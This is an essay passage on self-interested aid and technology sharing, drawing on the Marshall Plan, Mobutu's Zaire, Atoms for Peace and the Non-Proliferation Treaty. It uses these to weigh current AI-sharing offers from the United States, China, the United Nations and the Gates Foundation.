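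In *Buying Influence*, Stone (2010) finds a self-interested motive behind the most effective aid. Aid from six donors between 1990 and 2001 had the largest effects on growth where donors wanted to prevent security problems from spreading and the recipient had capable institutions.

Stone seems to disagree with Bearce and Tirone about whether self-interest ruins aid, but they may be describing different kinds of self-interest. In *Aid Allocation and Targeted Development in an Increasingly Connected World*, Bermeo (2017) distinguishes interests that a donor can satisfy without any development from interests that depend on it. A vote or a military base is worth the same to the donor even if the recipient's people stay poor, but a donor that wants fewer refugees or epidemics has to care whether its money improves lives.

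Bermeo studied aid from 23 donors to 156 recipients between 1973 and 2012. During the Cold War, aid went disproportionately to countries that bought the donor's weapons, traded with it or had been its colonies. After 2001, more of it went to poor, populous and nearby countries, and to those linked to the donor by trade or migration. Donors also gave to badly governed countries, but adapted the form of the aid to the quality of governance. This pattern fits a donor trying to reduce problems that might reach its own citizens, although Bermeo notes that where aid goes cannot prove why donors gave it. Giving on this basis still leaves out poor people in small, distant countries whose problems don't spread.

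Aid given for reasons unrelated to development can fall sharply when those reasons disappear, as it did in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, supported the West against communism in Africa. In 1988 rich countries gave Zaire $1.1 billion. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, they gave $152 million, although Zaire's people needed help as much as before.

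### The Marshall Plan

The Marshall Plan is the most famous case of self-interested giving that seems to have worked. Between 1948 and 1951, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly in grants, which was roughly 1 percent of American output a year. The same share of today's output would be about $300 billion, close to the estimated yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

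Marshall Plan money didn't go to the world's poorest people. Britain got the most, about $3.2 billion, and India, which was far poorer, got nothing. American officials feared that hunger and unemployment would bring Communists to power in France and Italy, and they wanted Europeans to be able to buy American goods. Both aims required Europe to recover, so the plan served the kind of interest that Bermeo says depends on development.

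Each government that received Marshall Plan aid had to promise to stabilise its currency, work towards a balanced budget and help lower trade barriers. It had to put the proceeds from selling American goods to its citizens into a special account, and it needed American approval to spend most of the money. Half of the goods had to travel on American ships. Before Italy's election in April 1948, Secretary of State George Marshall warned that aid would stop if the Communists won. The Soviet Union had been invited to the first talks but walked out, and it made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away.

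Historians still disagree about how much the Marshall Plan achieved. Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that recovery was well under way before the aid arrived and would mostly have continued without it. J. Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen agreed in 1991 that the aid was too small to speed up growth much through investment. But they credited it with changing policy, because the money made reform less painful and the conditions pushed governments towards open markets. This is plausible but hard to test, since many European politicians already wanted such reforms.

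The evidence is better for one small part of the programme. The United States took Italian managers to visit American factories and helped some firms get modern machines. An unexpected budget cut excluded many firms that had qualified, so Michela Giorcelli (2019) could compare similar firms with and without this help. Firms whose managers had made the trip were still doing better 15 years later, while the gains from new machines did not last long.

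This finding is relevant to AI because Microsoft could send either chips or engineers to Nairobi, and the engineers' knowledge might outlast the chips. The rest of the comparison is less encouraging. Western Europe already had skilled workers and working institutions and mainly lacked dollars, while Malawi lacks much more. The United States also needed European customers and soldiers for decades, whereas advanced AI might soon end a rich country's need for foreign workers.

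### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear technology is a closer parallel to a deal in which countries get access to AI in return for restraint. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training in exchange for promises not to use them for weapons. It also hoped to win over neutral countries before the Soviet Union did.

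The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this exchange a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that are able to help them develop it must do so, with particular regard for developing countries. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises also promise to negotiate on disarmament, but many other members complain that the five have done little to keep this promise.

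Some of the benefits of nuclear technology reached poor people. In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. But nuclear power stations went mostly to countries that could afford them.

The worst failure came in India. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier could enforce the promise. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from that reactor and called it peaceful, and it has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

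Researchers disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found something similar for the agency's own assistance with producing and processing nuclear fuel.

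Nicholas Miller (2017), however, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes make a bomb easier to build, but argues that they also make a secret project easier to detect, and that a country that relies on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power programme, and South Korea gave up the plant.

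The treaty itself probably helped. Countries that never wanted a bomb were the most willing to sign, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would overstate its effect. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American military protection of countries such as Japan and West Germany must explain part of the gap.

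On balance, the record supports sharing technology that the supplier can cut off, but not the few items that lead most directly to a weapon. Paid access to an AI model in a foreign data centre resembles reactor fuel, since the supplier can stop providing it. A copy of the model's weights is more like the plutonium plant, and in one respect worse, because the recipient can duplicate it for almost nothing.

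Peaceful and dangerous uses are also much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Turning a power reactor's fuel into a bomb takes further plants, which inspectors can look for. But an AI model that repairs a hospital's software may also be able to break into a bank, with no new equipment. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, which is large and uses a lot of power, but they would find it much harder to learn what the chips were doing.

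### What is on offer now

Current offers of AI differ widely in who benefits and what the giver expects in return. The table compares four of them.

| Giver | Who receives | What is shared | Terms | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI exports programme | Foreign buyers, especially allies and partners | Chips, data centres, models and applications, sold as packages | Buyers pay, sometimes with American public finance, and export controls apply | American leadership and less reliance on rivals' AI |
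| China, World AI Cooperation Organisation | Participating countries, with an emphasis on developing ones | Technical cooperation, training and work on common rules | Participation in a body that China proposed | Preventing a monopoly by a few countries and companies |
| United Nations, proposed global fund | Developing countries | Skills, data and computing power | Voluntary contributions | Narrowing the gap in AI capacity |
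| Gates Foundation | Poor people, mainly through health and development projects | Grants | Grantees must make the results affordable to those who need them | Equal value of every life |

President Trump created the American programme by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete AI packages for particular countries, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and investment. The order's stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The programme is mostly about sales, and only the public finance might count as benefit sharing. Companies have little commercial reason to target countries with scarce electricity and no money for data centres.

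China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation that same month, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products with developing countries. China had already promised them training courses. It has obvious strategic reasons to make these offers, which cost far less than a data centre. If many governments build their services on Chinese models, Chinese companies gain customers and China gains support when countries negotiate rules for AI.

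Recipients can use the competition between these two offers to get better terms, but the Cold War evidence suggests that neither supplier will insist on safety rules or honest procurement if it expects the customer to go to the other.

The United Nations fund has the broadest aims and the least certain funding. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. That is about 0.4 percent of what the biggest American AI companies will probably spend on infrastructure that year. Contributions would be voluntary, so governments and companies can praise the fund without paying into it. Donors gain little influence when an international body distributes their money, which makes the fund better for recipients but less attractive to strategic donors.

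The Gates Foundation doesn't need votes or export customers, and its pledge of $1 billion in September 2026 is the closest of the four to purely altruistic sharing. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI had already committed $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in African countries and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The patients give nothing in return, but OpenAI gains experience and perhaps future customers. As a private foundation, it isn't accountable to voters in the countries where it works. Bill Gates plans to close it by the end of 2045, so countries will eventually have to pay for these services themselves or find other donors.

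### When the two aims have coincided

Self-interested giving has helped recipients most when the donor could get what it wanted only if they did well. This was true of the Marshall Plan but not of payments to Mobutu. With AI, a system for detecting epidemics meets this condition because it protects the donor only if local clinics use it properly. A programme to create paying customers also meets the condition, at least for people who might soon have money to spend. Paying a government to vote for a set of AI rules does not, since the vote counts in full even if officials steal the money.

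Even then, the recipient has to be able to use the gift. Stone found the strongest effects where institutions were capable, and post-war Europe had capable institutions almost everywhere. The poorest people often live under weak governments, which makes them harder to help this way. Bermeo found that donors respond by changing the form of the aid, and they can partly get around the problem by paying a clinic or a household directly instead of a ministry.

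The giver must also be willing to stop giving if the recipient breaks the terms. The donors Bearce and Tirone studied could not credibly threaten to do so when they needed the recipient too much. The United States also needed Western Europe badly, but it seldom had to carry out a threat because many European governments wanted the reforms anyway. The threat worked on South Korea because the United States supplied something it wanted more than its plutonium plant. An AI supplier can likewise threaten to cut off access, provided no rival offers the same service with fewer conditions.

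Finally, the giver's interest has to last as long as the recipient's need. Donors' fear of the Soviet Union lasted until Europe was rebuilt, but it ended while people in Zaire were still very poor. Rich countries cut their aid by almost a quarter in 2025, even though epidemics and migration, which had seemed like more permanent reasons to give, were still problems.
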